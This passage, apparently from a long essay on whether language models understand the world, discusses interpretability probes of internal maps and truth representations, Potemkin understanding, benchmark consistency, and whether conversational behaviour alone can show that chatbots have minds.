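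The network makes mistakes because it has to fit thousands of intersections into a small space, so their vectors overlap and a signal for one intersection partly activates others. Training routes began nine moves from the destination, but half of the trips in the map test were more than about 32 moves long. Far from the destination and late in a trip, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the noise grows, and sometimes another intersection's signal becomes the strongest. When this happens, the turn the network picks is usually still possible, because intersections with similar vectors tend to allow the same turns. But in 8.5% of trips in the map test, the network made at least one turn where there was no street.

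Beckmann and colleagues then corrected the activity just before these illegal turns. In about a quarter of cases, the strongest signal was for an intersection that allowed different turns. Removing that signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 55%, and removing all the noise cut it by 80%. In another quarter, the true intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections interfered. Removing the noise in these cases cut the probability by 90%. They compared these edits with random edits of the same size.

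The errors closest to the frog's mistake are those where the wrong intersection has the strongest signal, because the network outputs a turn that suits a place where the taxi isn't. Errors from interference are more like a blurred gauge, since it is hard to say which place is being confused with which. These experiments are therefore good evidence that some of the network's errors involve misrepresentation, provided that the state is about the taxi's position at all.

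They also show that bad routes don't imply a bad internal map. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the probe placed the taxi at the correct intersection at the end of both routes. Vafa and colleagues were still right that the network is unreliable, which matters more than its internal map to anyone who wants to use it to drive a taxi. The reply covers only the network trained on random walks, and the other networks may have worse maps.

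### Orbits without forces

Vafa and other colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. Newton explained such paths with a force,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. One can also predict a planet's path without knowing this law. Kepler had already found that planets follow ellipses, and a network might simply continue the ellipse that fits a planet's earlier positions. The difference would matter if somebody doubled the mass of the star. Newton's law implies a new path, but the old ellipse gives no clue to it.

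To find out what structure a network has learned, the researchers give it a small amount of information about a new quantity and see how it extrapolates. If the transformer had organised its predictions around forces, it should have been able to work out other forces correctly from a few examples. Instead, its predicted forces followed a formula that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, for reasons that were still unclear.

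The network predicts accurately without the hoped-for causal structure, which fits the earlier point that training rewards correct predictions however a network arrives at them. But the test measures how easily a network can learn about forces from a few examples, which isn't quite the same as whether its activity already carries information about them. The taxi network is a reason for caution, because its poor results also suggested that it lacked something that was later found in it.

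### Places and truths

Othello-GPT and the taxi network were trained only on moves, but Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that Llama 2, an ordinary language model, encodes where places are. They used linear probes to read a place's coordinates from the network's activity when it processed the place's name.

Place names contain clues to location, since a town whose name ends in "-heim" is more likely to be in Germany than in Peru. Garg measured how well two- to four-letter sequences in the names predict location, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Predictions from the letters alone scored 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The probes closed between 63% and 77% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so Llama 2's activity carries a good deal of geographical information that isn't in the spelling. For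 New York City, however, where the names include boroughs and street numbers, the probes did little or no better than the letters.

Researchers have also built probes to detect, from a network's internal states, whether a statement is true. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on the same kinds of statements when "not" was added. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" might be detecting only that "Paris" and "France" often occur together. Adding "not" reverses which statement is true but leaves that association unchanged.

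Samuel Marks and Tegmark trained probes on plain and negated statements about cities, then tested them on negated statements about translations from Spanish. Garg found that a classifier trained only on the wording of the same statements did no better than chance on this test, while the probes were nearly always right.

The table compares Garg's baselines with the published scores. The probes in the last row predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity. But language models had generated the conversations through role-play meant to reveal those facts, so the text alone was enough to predict them.

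| What the probe reads | Baseline from the input alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | 80% | 74% |
| Othello squares as mine, yours or empty | 81% | 99% |
| Locations in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Truth, after training on comparisons of numbers and testing on translations | 49% | 97% |
| Truth, after training on plain and negated statements about cities and testing on negated translations | 50% | 96% to 99% |
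| Attributes of a chatbot's user | 92% to 98% | 94% to 98% |

The negated statements rule out simple word association, but they don't separate truth from what people generally accept, because nearly everyone who writes about Spanish agrees on what "perro" means. A test that separated the two would need statements like "London gets more rain than Rome", which is false but which many people believe.

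### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that findings like these make it hard to maintain that language models only match surface patterns. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. One example is a state in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is English text, text in another language or a photograph. Researchers at Anthropic found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates overlapping signals by describing each vector as a combination of a few items from a very long list. When they held the state at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical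 form. This shows that the state can affect the output, but an edit so far outside the normal range is weaker evidence about what the state does in ordinary use.

State-of-the-world understanding involves connecting concepts to form facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also include tracking a situation as it changes. Experiments suggest that when a name comes up, certain layers add related facts for later layers to use.

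Principled understanding brings many facts under one rule. A small transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on only 30% of the possible pairs but learned to answer the rest. Researchers found that it used a method based on waves, equivalent to placing each number on a circle and adding by rotation. Networks like this often memorise their examples first and learn the general method only after much more training.

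Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts much of this but argues that the ability to use a representation is different from the ability to acquire one. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so that both could answer every question about the map, including new ones. If researchers then gave both systems reports on which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different area, one might build a new map while the other kept the old one. No number of questions about the first map would have revealed this difference.

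The distinction limits what we can conclude from Othello-GPT. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took its board states as evidence that language models build world models and, to that extent, understand the world. Wu agrees that the network has a board state and uses it to predict moves. But the training process acquired this state from examples, and it doesn't follow that the finished network could work out the rules of a new game from a few examples of play. Similarly, the network that adds numbers understands one operation, but this is no evidence that it could identify another. Wu thinks that systems that solve puzzles by finding a rule in a few examples can provide evidence of this further ability, but the ability may belong to a larger system that combines the language model with a search program.

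On the working definition, a system understands causes in a domain if it can work out the effects of interventions in new cases, even if it can't discover the causes in another domain for itself. Wu's argument therefore counts against treating an internal model of one domain as a sign of general causal understanding, but not against causal understanding within that domain.

### Why a board isn't yet the outside world

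Wu deliberately leaves open what determines a state's content, and probes and edits don't settle it either. For example, one state in Othello-GPT tracks whether the disc on C3 is "mine". It carries that information and the network uses it, but it could be about a disc, a position in an abstract game or a pattern in a list of moves. It can hardly be about actual discs, because a program generated the 20 million games and nobody played them on a board. The experiment with shuffled names suggests that the state isn't about particular tokens. But the moves fully determine the board, so any difference on the board is also a difference in the list of moves, and no probe or edit can show which of the two the state is about.

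Rain is different, because a text can be wrong about the weather. Suppose every report in the training data says that Bergen was dry last Tuesday, when it actually rained. A state with the value "dry" matches the reports but not the weather. Researchers could make the network's answer true by changing the state to "raining", but calling this a correction assumes that the state was supposed to match the weather. In the taxi experiments, researchers made the same assumption when they used the real street map to decide which intersection was right. Whether they were entitled to it depends on what gives a state its content. On a theory that ties content to function, they were entitled to it if training preserved the state because it tracked the taxi's position.

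Experiments can still narrow the possibilities in cases where what people write differs from the facts. New York is further south than Rome, but many people would guess the opposite. Researchers could use a probe to read the latitudes of many pairs of cities like this from a language model's activity. If the errors followed popular misconceptions, that would suggest the states track what people write about places more closely than where the places are. If the latitudes were accurate despite the misconceptions, anyone explaining the states by text alone would have to attribute the accuracy to atlases and tables in the training data, which are reliable because somebody measured the places.

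In other cases, no experiment on the network could help. A network trained on routes through an invented city with exactly Manhattan's street plan could have the same weights as the taxi network, just as the networks on Earth and Twin Earth are identical. The only difference would be where the routes came from.

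## Can behaviour alone tell understanding from imitation?

Most people who use a chatbot can't read or edit its internal activity, so they can judge it only by what it writes. Whether that is enough depends on which explanations they are comparing, because an answer favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation.

### Which explanations predict different answers?

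Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that a falling barometer means a storm is coming. It may have a causal model of the weather, or it may rely only on the association between low readings and storms. The two explanations predict different answers only when the chatbot is asked about a barometer whose needle somebody has moved by hand. Textbooks often use this example, so a careful tester would invent a new one with the same structure.

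Now suppose the chatbot gets all the new cases right too. Its states might be about storms in their own right, or their content might be only derived, like a fuel gauge's. A well-made gauge is accurate, so someone who thinks the chatbot's content is derived needn't expect any wrong answers.

| Rival explanations | Where their predictions differ |
|---|---|
| Causal model or shortcut | Cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
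| Working out an answer or recalling it | Questions whose answers nobody has written down |
| Tracking the facts or tracking what people write | Subjects on which most people are wrong |
| Computing replies or finding them in Block's lookup table | Nowhere, though nobody could build the table |
| "Water" refers to H₂O or, on Twin Earth, to XYZ | Nowhere |
| Original or derived content | Perhaps nowhere |

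The last row is marked "perhaps" because a theory of content can add its own predictions. Butlin thought GPT-3's states were only about words, and so expected it to repeat common misconceptions. A model that avoided those misconceptions would be evidence against the view that its states are only about words, but the model might still have only derived content, as a good encyclopedia does.

### Working out the odds

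When two explanations do predict different answers, we can calculate how strongly a score favours one of them. Suppose a tester writes 20 new yes-or-no questions about causes. A system with a causal model gets each one right with probability 0.95, and a system that relies on a shortcut gets each one right with probability 0.6. If the questions are independent, the probability of exactly 19 right answers is

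with a causal model: 20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 = 0.377

with the shortcut: 20 × 0.6¹⁹ × 0.4 = 0.00049

A score of 19 therefore favours the causal model by about 770 to 1. A sceptic who started with odds of 100 to 1 against a causal model should now think the odds are nearly 8 to 1 in favour. Even a score of 15 favours the shortcut by about 33 to 1.

All this depends on the shortcut working only 60% of the time. If the wording of the questions gives away the answers, a system that uses the shortcut might also get 95% right. The score would then be no evidence for either explanation over the other, and the sceptic should still think the odds are 100 to 1 against understanding.

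Testers usually can't be sure whether their questions leak the answers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do. The probability that the shortcut produces a score of 19 is then

0.1 × 0.377 + 0.9 × 0.00049 = 0.038

and the odds fall from 770 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help, because with a 10% chance of a leak the odds can never exceed 10 to 1. It is better to check for leaks, as Clarke and colleagues did when they showed that a classifier with no causal model could get 87% on CLadder.

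### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what somebody does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner point out that a language model can perform well without the competence, because the test was in its training data or it can get the answers from superficial patterns. It can also have the competence and perform badly for unrelated reasons.

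Failures can mislead as much as successes. A score of 10 out of 20 on the imaginary test favours the shortcut by about 11 million to 1. But if there is a 10% chance that the required answer format reduces a system with a causal model to guessing, the odds drop to less than 7 to 1. This is a realistic worry, since GPT-5.5 scored 52% on CounterBench in one study and 84% in another.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of misleading result in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver has to work out how some coloured grids were changed and then change a new grid in the same way. They asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4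 proposed taking the second smallest of the numbers that occur least often, which happened to give the right answer.

OpenAI's o3 got 76% of these puzzles right when it received them as numbers, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its right answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. People saw pictures, so they had no numbers to distract them. When the models received pictures, as people had, o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right grid for 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. Judging by the grids alone would therefore overstate how well the models found the intended rules when they received numbers, and understate it when they received pictures.

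A stated rule is also behaviour, so this experiment didn't require looking inside the models. It shows that testers can learn more from behaviour by asking for more than the answer.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model understands a concept, although we usually accept it as good evidence that a person does. They say exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly, so one question can expose the mistake.

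Let f be somebody's interpretation of a concept, meaning how they sort definitions and examples into valid and invalid ones, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A model might interpret a concept in a way no human would, so that it correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person but gets others wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

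"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would have got 50% wrong. The paper reports the misclassification rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

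*Let's Look at Another "LLMs Lack True Understanding" Paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study tested no people. Both objections are fair. The post also halves all three error rates to undo the doubling, but the study doubled only the classification rate, according to its note, so the other two rates remain 40%.

The formal definition is also too strict to be very useful by itself. A poet who miscounts a syllable once no longer matches f* on every example, and so would have potemkin understanding of haikus. A more useful definition would consider how often someone makes such mistakes and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

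Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The point about definitions depends less on the models' age, because training text contains many definitions of a haiku, and a model is likely to give a correct one whether or not it can write a haiku.

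### Getting easy questions right every time

Current models still get some very easy questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in a family share the same task but differ in their details. The table compares a model's accuracy on a single try with its chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each.

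| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues argue that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they nearly always succeed at least once in 16 tries. That is a low standard, since guessing might also meet it. Their better evidence is that failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. When the 12 best models got any questions in a family wrong, the errors were usually on just one of the four questions. A model that couldn't count objects should have trouble with all four questions in a counting family.

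These failures also follow a pattern. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Something about that question must be hard for these models, even though the task is the same in all four.

About 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, and only two of the 136 families test causal reasoning, so the exam provides little evidence about whether models understand causes. But in about 8% of wrong answers, the model made an error that looks like imitation, either accepting a false premise or solving a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given.

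### What do mathematical discoveries show?

The same generation of models has solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Both results are in a form that a computer can check step by step.

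Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have recalled them. Luck can't explain them either. A checker lets a system make many attempts and keep the one that works, which is one reason a model can prove a famous theorem and still miscount mugs. But picking tokens at random would almost certainly never produce a long proof, so something must have guided the search. A sceptic can say that the models only recombined methods they had read about, but human mathematicians do a lot of that too.

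The discoveries are much weaker evidence that a model's states are about physical things. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water flows, but a proof about them would be just as valid if there were no water, or if a different substance took its place, as on Twin Earth. A program can check the proof without any information about liquids. The models were therefore no less likely to succeed if none of their states were about water.

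The discoveries also don't show that a model knows what causes what. A good mathematician can work out the effect of an intervention from a causal graph, but someone has to supply the graph. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the survival figures fit both a graph in which the drug helps and one in which it harms, and a doctor could not determine by mathematical proof which graph is right.

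### Taking conversation at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ordinary conversation already provides good evidence that chatbots have minds. Their argument has three steps:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, as anyone who talks to it can observe.
2. Something that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and something that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions come from intentions and goals.
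3. Therefore, ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals.

They claim that behaving a certain way is strong evidence of having a mind, not that it is what having a mind consists in, so they don't see thought experiments like the Chinese room as a problem. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, he might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him.

Cappelen and Dever defend the first step by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds. We almost never take a refrigerator to have a mind or a person to lack one, and they put our accuracy at well over 99%. But refrigerators can't hold a long conversation, and until recently almost everything that could was human, so we had little chance to find out how often a mindless thing that could hold one would fool us. If it would fool us 1% of the time, our impression favours a mind by about 100 to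 1, but if it would fool us half the time, the ratio is only about 2 to 1.

Cappelen and Dever reply that Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, ELIZA, never fooled people for long. But even a long conversation may not expose imitation in a system that learned from an enormous amount of human writing and then from people's ratings of its replies.

They also point to how people talk about chatbots. If you say your refrigerator is angry, you will back down when asked whether refrigerators really get angry, but you will stand by saying that ChatGPT told you how to get from Heathrow to central London. But you would also stand by saying that a road sign told you to turn left, even though you don't think the sign has a mind.

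The second step is reasonable for people, and Cappelen and Dever are right that exams would be pointless without it. The results on definitions are a reason to be more cautious about taking it with models. If a model can define a rhyme scheme but can't write in it, one correct answer is a less reliable sign of related knowledge and beliefs than it would be in a person.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They ask whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind. On their account, having beliefs and desires requires both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of such internal states, partly from the experiments on Othello-GPT, and so don't rely on behaviour alone. For dispositions to act, they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is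 that the model is pursuing goals. The way models play games suggests that their outputs might be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

It is reasonable to require stable answers, because attributing a belief to a model would explain very little if the model changed its answer whenever somebody renamed the characters in a question. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that the best models are now fairly stable on simple questions, though it didn't test whether they pursue goals.

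Cappelen and Dever think we should start with observation rather than theory. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog, and we find out whether someone speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to them. This is a good defence of their approach, but observation can mislead us in unusual cases. People looked at whales for centuries and thought they were fish. Cappelen and Dever accept that later evidence could overturn a first impression.

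If original and derived content predict exactly the same replies, even a perfect judge could not tell from conversation alone which one a chatbot has.

### Do we hold people to a lower standard?

Defenders of AI often complain that sceptics excuse mistakes in people but count the same mistakes against models. Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and adults remember things that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be just as unfair if they dismissed us because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

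This is a good reply to the claim that one silly mistake shows there is no mind, but it goes too far if it means that failures are never evidence. A child or chatbot that gets most of 20 new questions about a set of causes wrong probably doesn't understand those causes, unless something else got in the way.

The complaint about standards applies to some of the research. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people answered only one question from each family, with one try each, and got 90.8% right. The best models scored higher on a single try, although the exam included only questions that at least three out of four people had answered correctly and that some model had got wrong. Nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 tries right. People also accept false premises. On a question left out of the exam, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

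But the same answer can support different conclusions about a person and a model, even when both are held to the same standard. Suppose nine in ten people who understand haikus can define one, and only one in ten of those who don't. A correct definition then favours understanding by 9 to 1. Now suppose a model would give a correct definition 95% of the time if it could use the concept and 90% of the time if it couldn't. The same definition then favours understanding by barely more than 1 to 1.

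This reasoning can also count in models' favour. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was one of the easiest tasks for people and one of the hardest for models. If a person couldn't count the mugs on a table, we would doubt their algebra, but the same mistake by a model is little reason to doubt its algebra.

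When a friend texts that it is raining, we have evidence beyond the text. We know that she has a body and a past like ours and has often been rained on, so we have good reason to think her message expresses a thought about rain. For a chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be a record of what it was trained on and what its training rewarded. Its developer has that record, but its users usually don't.
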